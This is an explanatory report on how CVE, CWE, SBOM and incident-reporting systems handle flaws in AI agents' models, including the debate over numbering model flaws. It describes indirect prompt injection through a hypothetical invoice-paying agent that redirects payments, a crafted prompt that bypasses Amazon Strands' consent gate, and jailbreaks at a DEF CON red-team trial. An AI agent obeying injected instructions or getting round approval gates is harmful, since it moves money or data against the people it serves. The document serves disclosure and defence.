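# Tracking vulnerabilities and reporting incidents when the flaw is in an AI agent's model

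## How software flaws are listed, numbered and reported, and why model flaws fit badly

Vulnerability management is the branch of computer security that finds weaknesses in software, tells the people who run that software, and fixes the weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It relies on a few shared records. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product. A CVE record, issued under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which began in 1999, gives a publicly known vulnerability a number that everybody can use. Incident reports cover cases where damage has already happened. This system developed around programs, which are text that somebody wrote and that stays the same until somebody changes it.

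This arrangement is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions, such as sending a payment or editing a record. That software can have ordinary bugs, which can be recorded in the usual way. But the model itself can also misbehave, for instance by obeying an instruction in an email it was only supposed to summarise. This is a model-level flaw, a weakness in a trained model's behaviour that can't be traced to a single line of code or removed with an ordinary patch. People disagree about whether the existing records can accommodate such flaws, and about what to use if they can't.

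### One bug, from discovery to patch

The handling of a 2025 bug in React, a widely used library for building websites, shows the system working. Part of React lets a visitor's browser call functions on the website's server, and the server decoded the incoming requests unsafely. An attacker with no account could send a crafted request and run their own code on the server. Lachlan Davidson reported the bug, now numbered CVE-2025-55182 and nicknamed React2Shell, on 29 November 2025. According to React (2025), security researchers at Meta confirmed the report the next day, a fix existed on 1 December, and on 3 December the maintainers published the fix and disclosed the flaw together.

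Meta assigned the React flaw its number. NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists "Facebook, Inc." as the source of the record. The company is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which in many cases is the supplier of the faulty product. A record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, and should also name the repaired versions. For React, these could be listed exactly, with the bug present in versions 19.0.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0 of three packages and fixed in 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1.

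Two more labels help sort flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and React2Shell scored 10.0. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of mistake rather than individual flaws, and React2Shell belongs to CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the score, the class and the list of versions on one page, *CVE-2025-55182* (2025). Because everyone uses the same number, a defender in Madrid can tell that this page describes the same flaw as the American entry.

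A company reading the news on 3 December still had to find out whether it had the faulty code anywhere, which was not obvious because Next.js, React Router and several other frameworks included the React packages or depended on them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps with this search. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries, describes a nested list of components, with each one's producer, name, version and cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of the exact file). If the list is complete and does not contain the vulnerable component, the company can conclude that the new vulnerability does not affect it. A company whose SBOM does list the component may still be unaffected, since a React application that runs nothing on a server was safe whatever packages it contained.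 A supplier in that position can say so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which declares whether a known vulnerability affects a given product.

For a time, the same flaw had a second number, CVE-2025-66478, for its appearance in Next.js. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* records that this number has since been merged into the first. The CVE rules require this because products that are vulnerable through shared code must share a number.

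Two days after disclosure, CISA added the bug to its list of vulnerabilities under active exploitation, with a deadline of 26 December for action. Four days later it brought the deadline forward to 12 December. In March 2026 the legal publisher LexisNexis confirmed that intruders had reached some of its servers. The intruders, not the company, claimed that they had got in through React2Shell on 24 February, nearly twelve weeks after the fix came out. LawNext's *LexisNexis confirms data breach* (2026) reports that LexisNexis told law enforcement, hired forensic investigators and informed the affected customers. The company said the servers held mostly data from before 2020. The vulnerability had now led to an incident, which was a matter for the people who answer for losses rather than those who repair software.

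### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its accounts payable. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email to a shared mailbox, extracts the amount and bank details, compares them with the supplier's record, edits the record if something has changed, and issues the payment. The company rents the agent's model from a provider over the internet. It has added a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a connector to the mailbox, and tools for editing records and sending money. Payments below a certain sum go out without a human check.

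An attacker can steal the money by sending an email, without breaking into anything. The message or its attached invoice contains text telling the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when, as here, the text arrives in material the agent reads as part of its work. If the agent complies, it edits the supplier's record, and payment for that supplier's next genuine invoice goes to the wrong account. Every tool has worked as its programmer intended. The mailbox delivered the mail, the database accepted an edit from an authorised user, and the bank carried out a valid order.

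Human clerks also fall for forged letters about new bank details. The clerk is deceived about a fact, whereas the agent has mistaken a stranger's text for an order.

Prompt injection has had its own weakness class, CWE-1427, since November 2024. Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, republishes the entry as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The class covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions. In one of the entry's examples, a small program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots. A line of code patches this by rejecting any input other than "CWE-" followed by digits. In another, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when asked. The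 fix there is only a longer system prompt that forbids disclosure, and the entry includes a warning that nobody can confirm the behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

Like the joke-teller, the invoice agent cannot reject everything except digits, because its job is to read free text from strangers. This is also a reason to be wary of the entry's "High" effectiveness rating for sanitising input, which fits poorly with its observation that a model often cannot distinguish malicious language in a prompt from the rest. The entry's advice to redesign the joke-teller so that the prompt contains no secret is more promising. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to remove its ability to change bank details.

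CWE-1427 covers prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, although its title doesn't use that term. According to its notes, however, indirect injection, which results from trusting a third party's material, may have a different root cause and need a different class. The invoice case may therefore fall outside CWE-1427.

### Five assumptions that fail

The React bug was either in a given version or not. A model flaw may show up in only some runs, so it can be unclear whether an agent is vulnerable. Suppose a tester sends the same poisoned invoice to the agent 200 times, and the agent changes the bank details six times. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 tries would have a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97^20, if the tries are independent), which is why CWE-1427 advises running each test case several times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal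 for a common form for reporting AI flaws, makes the general point that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

Ordinary software also has erratic bugs, and these do get CVE numbers, so chance alone does not exclude a flaw from the system. In a race condition, for example, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, and the failure may show up once in a thousand runs. A programmer can find the two operations in the source and force them into order, which reduces the failure rate to zero, but has no comparable place to look for the flaw in the invoice agent.

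Versions are a separate problem. Anyone can check which version of React they run, but the user of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, since the provider may change the model behind the name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to deal with a report they need the model, the version, the route of access and the location. Even the exact model version would not be enough, because, as Turri (2026) observes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, the behaviour of AI systems depends closely on the context of deployment. Suppose two companies use the same model to process invoices, but only one phones every supplier before accepting new bank details. That company can catch a poisoned email with a phone call, while the same email costs the other company money. It seems that a report has to identify the deployment, meaning one particular agent in use,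 made up of a model version with its system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards and human checks.

Hosting alone is a lesser obstacle. The CVE Program already has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. CISA treats the rapid changes in such services as a complication for SBOMs that automatic snapshots could ease.

Flaws in a hosted model are also harder to reproduce. Anyone who doubts a reported flaw in React 19.1.0 can still install that version and see the failure. Once a provider has altered a hosted model, an outsider may be unable to show that the reported behaviour ever occurred, or that it has stopped. The details that might help, such as the model's architecture and learned weights, may be a trade secret. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Position*, which argues that security incidents involving AI need their own reporting scheme. They add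 that known exploits matter more than known weaknesses, because everybody knows that models have certain kinds of vulnerabilities, but people usually don't know whether attackers use them.

A provider can train a model to resist injected instructions, and a deployer can put a filter in front of it. Either may reduce successful attacks from six in 200 attempts to one, but neither closes the hole for good, as a software release like version 19.0.1 does. CWE-1427 therefore calls for new tests whenever the model or its weights change. A flaw without a patch can still get a CVE number, because the rules tell CNAs to assign one whether or not a fix exists. But the lack of a patch makes vulnerabilities harder to count, because CNAs decide whether they have one or two partly by asking whether each is "independently fixable". If two differently worded emails both redirect a payment, training that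 suppresses one may or may not suppress the other, and no one can tell without trying.

Last, the React bug had an owner. The flaw in the invoice agent has at least four candidates: the provider that trained the model, the maker of the email connector, the developer who wrote the system prompt, and the company that let payments go out unchecked. Turri notes that it is hard to trace an AI system's visible behavior back to its cause. The CVE rules do cover products that inherit a weakness by using another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; if it can't, a single number covers them all. For agents, the choice depends on whether there is a secure way to let a language model read strangers' email and move money, and the parties disagree about that.

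The CVE rules fit even worse when one attack works on many models, which Longpre and colleagues say can happen. Competing providers do not share vulnerable code, so the rules would tend to give each model its own number, even though the attack is the same.

The CVE system can be extended to cover erratic behaviour and hosted products, and to some extent it already has been. The lack of a patch and of an obvious owner is a more serious problem, because a CVE record is useful mainly when a particular reader can learn from it what to install.

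### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Part of the disagreement is over terms. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Their wording closely follows the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which also uses the phrase "conditions or behaviors" but covers only security policy. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, the invoice agent's tendency to follow instructions in the emails it receives is a flaw from the day it goes into service, before anybody has attacked it.

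The same scheme defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals say "vulnerability", usually with an attacker in mind, and safety engineers say "hazard". If the agent tends to pay an invoice twice when the supplier sends a reminder, "hazard" is the natural word because no attacker is involved.

An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy. The stolen payment is an incident. So is the unauthorised change to the supplier's record, even if a clerk reverses it before any money moves, because the agent has already broken policy. If the agent had only proposed the change and an approver had refused it, that would have been a near miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. Bieringer and colleagues define the term more broadly. They count potential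 compromises as security incidents, including the results of red-teaming (attacks that testers stage to find weaknesses), but accept that a stricter definition may be better later. Two incident databases may therefore be counting different kinds of event.

### Five views of what to record

There are five main views of what to do about flaws of this kind:

1. Number flaws in applications: CVE records should go to the product that gave a model too much power or too little protection, since that product has a supplier who can change it.
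2. Keep separate records for models: a flaw in a model's behaviour needs its own kind of entry, because it can affect many products and has no faulty code to point to.
3. List components: an SBOM extended to models, datasets and other AI parts would let organisations find out what they depend on when news of a flaw arrives.
4. Report harm: the law should require reports of incidents, which people can recognise by their consequences even when nobody can explain the cause.
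5. Measure each deployment: what matters is how often attacks succeed against a particular agent with its particular tools and safeguards, so that is the thing to test and record.

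## The case for numbering flaws in applications, not in models

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on NVIDIA's developer site, argues in detail for giving CVE numbers to applications.

### NVIDIA's argument

To NVIDIA, a trained model is a file of numbers. It does nothing until a framework (the software that loads and runs it) and an application put it to use, and programmers make their mistakes in those. When somebody proposes a CVE for a model, NVIDIA thinks the proposal usually describes one of three things:

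1. A bug in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure session handling. The CVE belongs to that software.
2. A supply-chain problem, such as tampered weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), poisoned training data or a compromised repository. Supply-chain security measures are the better way to track these.
3. A statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to inputs that an attacker has doctored. NVIDIA does not count these as vulnerabilities, and expects the application's designers to contain them.

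Some flaws are easy to place outside the model. For example, certain model file formats can carry executable code that runs when a framework opens the file. Converting the model to a safer format removes the danger without changing the weights, so the fault must lie with the format or the framework.

The statistical behaviours are more contentious, and NVIDIA's argument about them relies on a comparison with blind SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can add other commands. In the blind version, the site never displays the data, but an attacker can send the database a long series of yes-or-no queries and infer each answer from how the site responds, recovering a secret one bit at a time. The vulnerability is in the website, because the database worked as designed.

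NVIDIA sees the same pattern in attacks on models. Someone who sends a model many queries to copy it, or to learn whether a particular record was in its training data, gets normal output every time. The application should have restricted access or detected the queries. NVIDIA treats jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions, the same way.

NVIDIA then proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function of inference in a way that violates a security property? Would a CVE help users find and fix a problem specific to this model, rather than only restate that all models are open to a certain class of attack? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It would presumably do so for the invoice agent, since the model processed the email as it processes any text, and other models can fail in the same way. The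 fault would lie with whoever let the agent change bank details based on an email.

NVIDIA accepts that a CVE for a model may be worthwhile in one case, when an attacker has added samples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are then a particular file that people can identify and avoid. Even so, NVIDIA thinks that checks on where the data came from often deal with the problem better.

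### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability partly supports NVIDIA's argument. The weakness must be in a product, an attacker must be able to exploit it, and the result must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a model that merely makes things up doesn't qualify. But a weakness can qualify without any malfunction if it allows a breach of security policy, written or unwritten, as with the vulnerable part of React, which also did what its code specified.

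The rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in a clause that forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology involved. The same clause lists cloud services. A CNA therefore cannot refuse a number only because the flaw is in a model. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision, it should err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

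A weakness in a mathematical algorithm already has a CVE number. The rules allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when circumstances outside a product change, and one of the examples is CVE-2004-2761, which concerns a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers grew more powerful. Many products may use such an algorithm, and it still computes what its designers intended, so NVIDIA's description of models as mathematical systems performing as designed would fit it fairly well.

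The CNA rules contain a provision similar to NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights. It lets CNAs treat a product as having a vulnerability if somebody has modified it to be malicious.

Another rule, which the programme clarified in August 2026, causes difficulty for prompt injection. CNAs should not find a vulnerability merely because someone can get past an inherently imperfect detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. A filter that screens incoming email for injected instructions seems to be such a technique. Suppose a poisoned invoice gets past the filter and the agent redirects a payment. On NVIDIA's reasoning the model has no vulnerability, because it performed inference as designed, and under this rule the filter probably has none either. The flaw would get a number only if the application lacked a firmer limit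 it ought to have had, such as a confirmation step before bank details change.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024. That December, a member of the CVE Board (2024), which manages the assignment rules, urged the group to define limits for AI-related CVEs before outside organisations did. The group then surveyed its members on which cases should get a CVE number. In January the CVE Board (2025) heard that the results were "surprisingly mixed", which suggests that even specialists who had volunteered to work on the subject disagreed.

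By June 2025 the group was writing a playbook for assessing and numbering AI-related vulnerabilities, with a first draft due in July. The CVE Board discussed a draft on 1 October. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in the way software loads models, and its drafters emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, although "most" allows for exceptions. Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

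There is no sign that the programme has published the playbook. The CVE Board's minutes for 29 October 2025 note only that AI-related vulnerabilities deserved deeper coverage at the next workshop, and its minutes for 21 January (CVE Board, 2026) don't mention the playbook. The August 2026 revision of the assignment rules added nothing specific to AI.

The playbook's likely advice on prompt injection is known only secondhand, from Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran. In *No CVE, no problem*, he reports an early conclusion by the group that an injection that essentially bypasses detection should generally get no number, while one that produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can have one. That fits the rule about imperfect detection. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a rude poem would get no number, whereas an injection that makes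 an email assistant reveal private messages could. The invoice theft would probably qualify too, because an outsider has altered a record without authority. But the conclusion only establishes that there is a vulnerability, not which product's record should carry it.

### Hosted services and OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Under its policy of 20 November 2025, it generally assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to issues on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. It has no explicit rule for prompt injection. An injection that made ChatGPT leak a user's files would presumably count as a security matter, but it would not normally get a number if the flaw were on OpenAI's servers.

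Such a policy makes sense in that users have nothing to install once OpenAI has repaired its servers. Microsoft nevertheless began an initiative in June 2024 to publish CVEs for cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from customers, and the CVE Board noted that December that Google had followed its example. EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in the Microsoft-hosted assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is numbered CVE-2025-32711. Customers with nothing to patch may still want to know that an assistant could have exposed their mail, for instance so that they can look for signs of an intrusion or decide what the assistant should be able to read in future.

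A supplier's refusal to number a flaw is not always final. If the flaw is already public and the responsible CNA declines to number it, or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the CVE hierarchy must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, that body must direct another CNA to assign the number. A CNA also counts as declining if it has documented in advance that it will not assign a number, as OpenAI arguably has in its policy for server-side issues.

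### Prompt injections that have numbers

Prompt injection flaws do get CVE numbers when they affect a product with releases. CIRCL republishes such records under CWE-1427, the weakness class for prompt injection. One of them, CVE-2024-3303, concerns GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion closed to outsiders.

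Apart from the method of attack, the GitLab record is much like React's. A researcher reported the flaw through a bug bounty programme, GitLab assigned the number and published the record in February 2025, and the severity score was 6.4 out of 10. The flaw affects three ranges of versions, beginning with 16.0, and the remedy is to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later. The record does not identify the language model GitLab uses, and an administrator can upgrade without knowing it. The record also does not describe what the upgrade changed, and its technical references require permission to view, so an outsider can't tell from the record whether GitLab closed the route to private issues or only made the attack less likely to succeed.

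An August 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of another public vulnerability catalogue, explains the flaw more clearly. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building agents, has a consent gate where a person approves code before the agent runs it. A crafted prompt could bypass the gate by having one tool call another in a mode that skips the approval step. Amazon's remedy is to upgrade to version 0.8.5, which is the sort of repair NVIDIA has in mind. The model may follow malicious prompts as readily as before, but if the gate now works, a person can refuse what the model proposes.

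The record for Windsurf, a coding tool, fits NVIDIA's scheme less neatly. The flaw, CVE-2025-36730, lets a specially written file name enter the user's prompt, where Windsurf follows it as an instruction. The security company Tenable, which assigned the number, described the affected setup as version 1.10.7 in Write mode "using SWE-1 model". But the affected-product field lists only Windsurf and its version, and there is no entry for a repaired release. Someone running 1.10.7 with a different model can't tell from the record whether the flaw affects them. Tenable may have named the model only because it tested that one.

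### How many records concern AI

Maugeri (2025) tried to count such records in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study of about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 presented at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The CVE Program's working group was still planning tags for AI-related records in May 2025, so Maugeri built a classifier from several AI agents. It follows an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The classifier sorted records into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, then mapped the adversarial ones to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST.

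About 1.57% of the records, or some 2,000, concerned AI. Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial threats made up 0.52%, or about 670. "Supply chain" has a different meaning here than in NVIDIA's usage and includes ordinary bugs in the software that AI systems depend on. Adversarial records became more common from 2024.

These figures cannot show that flaws in models are rare, because they cover only the flaws that CNAs agreed to number. If CNAs turn away flaws in models, few will appear on the list however common they are. The figures therefore support NVIDIA's position less than they appear to, even though two thirds of the AI-related records concern familiar kinds of software fault. A record in the adversarial category also does not necessarily involve a flaw in a model, as the GitLab case illustrates.

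Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a low rate would matter because the categories are so small. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, it would produce about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The finding that AI-related records are a small share of the list probably holds, but the adversarial total and the trend since 2024 are less reliable.

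### When the application can block the harm

NVIDIA's approach works well when the application can prevent the damage whatever the model does. Suppose a software company sells an accounts-payable agent to many customers, and the agent by default changes suppliers' bank details without asking anyone. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat default settings that directly enable exploitation as vulnerabilities. The company can then publish a record, list the affected versions and release a new version that requires a clerk to confirm each change by telephone, so customers know what to install. If a customer later switches the confirmation off, against clear documentation, that choice is not a vulnerability in the product.

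However, the comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks. Web programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Application developers cannot do the same for a language model because, according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, the model's designers built it to treat all instructions as legitimate. If a database could not reliably separate data from commands, the database itself would probably have been assigned CVE numbers.

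Application developers can limit what the model can do. This is little inconvenience to an accounts department, because suppliers seldom change banks and a clerk can check each change. It is a bigger drawback when the agent's freedom to act is the reason for buying it. An assistant that reads and answers all of a manager's email on its own will lose much of its value if a person has to approve every reply.

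The answer to NVIDIA's question about whether a model has failed at its intended function also depends on how that function is defined. If the function is to turn input into output, no model that runs can fail at it. But a provider that trains its model to resist injected instructions may advertise that resistance. If the model then obeys instructions in a stranger's email, it has failed at something the provider intended it to do. Because the CVE definition depends on security policy, what the provider has promised seems to matter more than whether the model performed inference.

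### When many applications share one model

Suppose forty companies sell invoice agents built on the same model, and the same text gets all forty agents to change bank details. On NVIDIA's view, this would produce up to forty CVE records, one for each product that lacks a proper check. That is reasonable if each vendor can add the check, and it is consistent with the CVE rule on shared functionality. But every vendor must discover the problem for itself. If the records resemble GitLab's, readers won't learn that the products share a model. And if the provider retrains the model, all forty products may become safer or more dangerous at once, without a new version of any of them.

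The rules give no clear guidance on whether to count such a case as one flaw or forty. If a model's weights count as code, the rule that eliminated the separate Next.js number for the React flaw would require one number for all forty invoice agents, and that number would naturally go to the model. Attacks that also work on competing models make the question harder.

NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights is hard to limit to poisoning. It rests on the weights being "a discrete, trackable artifact", but so are weights in which the same dangerous trigger arose by accident. In both cases, a company that has downloaded the file needs to be told to stop using it. NVIDIA could answer that accidental weaknesses are far too numerous to list and that most of them are common to all models. That is a good reason not to assign a number to the general tendency to follow injected instructions. It does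 not apply to a specific, reproducible failure that one model has and its competitors lack, which would seem to pass NVIDIA's own test of being peculiar to one model.

The worry about filling the CVE list with noise has become more pressing. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July on AI tools that find bugs, some participants described at least tenfold increases in the reports they receive, many of them duplicates or false alarms. A record stating that a certain model sometimes obeys injected text would give them more to read but no fix to install. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security was less worried about growth. He argued at the same forum that CVE is a system for naming vulnerabilities and that a longer list does not by itself mean defenders are losing control.

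Much of the disagreement is about what a CVE number is for. People who see it as a request for repair have reason to withhold it until there is something somebody can repair. Others see it as a name, which a flaw in a model needs as soon as people in different organisations have to discuss it. The rules support the second view, since they call for numbers whether or not a fix exists.

Numbering flaws in applications is also difficult for the company that built its own invoice agent. CNAs should not assign numbers to products that were never publicly available, and this agent, with its private system prompt and tools, was never released. Its owner can add a confirmation step without a public record. Other companies that have built similar agents from the same model would benefit from a warning, but they have no application in common that could be given a CVE. If the mailbox connector is sound,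 the model is the only faulty product they share.

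## The case for separate records of flaws in models

Companies that have built private agents on the same model could still warn one another if there were a public record about the model itself. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities, asked early on whether an ordinary CVE could serve as that record.

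### CERT/CC's thought experiment

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen, from discovery through to response, if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Its examples are image classifiers rather than agents.

CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, warning that attackers can force errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its mistakes. Under the CVE rules of the time, this flaw in an algorithm seemed to deserve exactly one CVE number, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to classify it as a type of weakness, like the entries in CWE. Nobody owns gradient descent, and some models have little exposure to an attacker's input. Many organisations also commit to fixing anything with a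 CVE number promptly, but the only known remedy was to put several layers of defence around the model.

The second case was a flaw in particular trained models. Other researchers had printed a T-shirt with a pattern that hid its wearer from two popular person detectors. A record for a specific model allows more specific advice. The operator of a camera system could, for instance, require uniforms or switch to infrared, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. CVE-2019-8760 may already be a record of this kind. It concerned Apple's Face ID software, and Apple fixed the problem by improving the machine-learning models, though it released no details.

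Spring and colleagues concluded that the changes would be "simultaneously minor and revolutionary", and made no strong recommendation. The CVE rules would not need to change, and they expected no more than several hundred extra records a year, against about 20,000 CVEs assigned in 2019. But nobody knew how to repair the flaws, so the records would stay open indefinitely. Severity scores would help little, because most flaws in trained models would probably score above 9. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and since a classifier might steer a car, the gradient-descent flaw scored 10.0, the same as React2Shell. Security teams also could not easily find the affected systems, because scanners identify software versions and suppliers rarely reveal which model a product contains.

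The estimate of several hundred records is probably too low today. It dates from a time when attacks on models usually came from researchers, who published them in papers. Now anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing a message.

### When a mistake counts as a flaw

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a separate system in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They modelled it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the supplier and allows time for a fix before publishing. Their equivalent of a CVE would be a CFE, for Common Flaws and Exposures. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". This is narrower than the definition Longpre and colleagues later adopted, because it requires somebody to have defined the intent and scope first.

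The scheme needs a statistical threshold because people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter lets some spam through, and its supplier learns almost nothing from a report of one missed email. Even thousands of missed emails may only require an update to the training data. But a method that reliably gets any message past the filter is worth reporting.

The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. Suppose the provider of its model states that the model obeys injected instructions in at most 1% of attempts of a specified kind. A tester who succeeds once in 200 independent attempts has no evidence against that figure, since a model with a rate of exactly 1% would obey at least once in 87% of such tests. Six successes would be fairly good evidence that the figure is wrong, because a model with that rate would obey six or more times in only about 1.6% of tests. The tester must also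 report the failed attempts, because anyone can make a model look bad by running thousands of prompts and submitting only the ones that worked. For some behaviour a single occurrence is too many, and Cattell and colleagues would leave it to case-by-case judgement to decide when that applies.

A threshold requires a promise to measure against. Cattell and colleagues would put that promise in the model card, the document where a developer describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. The developer would state the intent there, with figures where possible. In one of their examples, a vendor promises that its malware detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten, measured over all the data of any customer with more than 100 devices. The developer would also state the scope, chiefly to exclude known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within a year.

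A reporter sends the vendor the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor checks whether the data supports the argument, then decides whether the behaviour breaches the stated intent and scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data to see whether the reporter's sample was misleading. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version of the model can return in a later one.

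The drawback is that a vendor who promises little is unlikely to break a promise. Cattell and colleagues themselves contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model, which Mistral meant other developers to adapt. Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope when enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't say how many people are enough.

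### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024 the organisers tested the scheme publicly at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which they had deliberately given a model card with claims it could not meet. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

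People from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and sent most of them back at the first check. The most common fault was that a report contained only one prompt that produced a bad answer, which illustrated a known kind of failure. The judges then introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small prize kept people interested, but it brought in so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed at first that single prompts did not count, and later that jailbreaks no longer earned the small prize, but went on to build systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350.

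Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up. The card had claimed support for all common uses, so this was a valid flaw, and the judges responded by amending the card to exclude legal advice. Users who read the new card know not to rely on the model for that purpose. But the model had not changed, and a vendor could deal with many flaws this way.

The trial also partly supported NVIDIA's position. While processing reports, the judges found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of returning a refusal itself. Some of the jailbreaks therefore succeeded partly because of the way the model was connected to its filter.

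### Twelve forms, and one meant to feed them

At DEF CON the participants could walk over to the judges' table. Elsewhere, somebody who finds a flaw in a model must first work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had 7. A selection, with the form they built themselves in the last row, gives an idea of the variety:

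| Form | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security, via Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (via HackerOne) | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any system | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

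Longpre and colleagues identified five problems with the existing systems:

1. Reporters can't find them. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
2. Their scope is unclear and their classifications don't match. Google, for example, describes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme.
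3. They collect different information, and often omit what a developer needs in order to act.
4. Reports tend to stay where they arrive. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
5. Almost none advises on evidence that is illegal to possess. Someone who reports that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may commit an offence by keeping or sending the proof.

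The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether somebody with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types and determine which further questions appear. A tester who gets the invoice agent to redirect a payment in a trial run would answer no and then yes, and would see the questions for a vulnerability. After a real theft, the same person would see the questions for a security incident.

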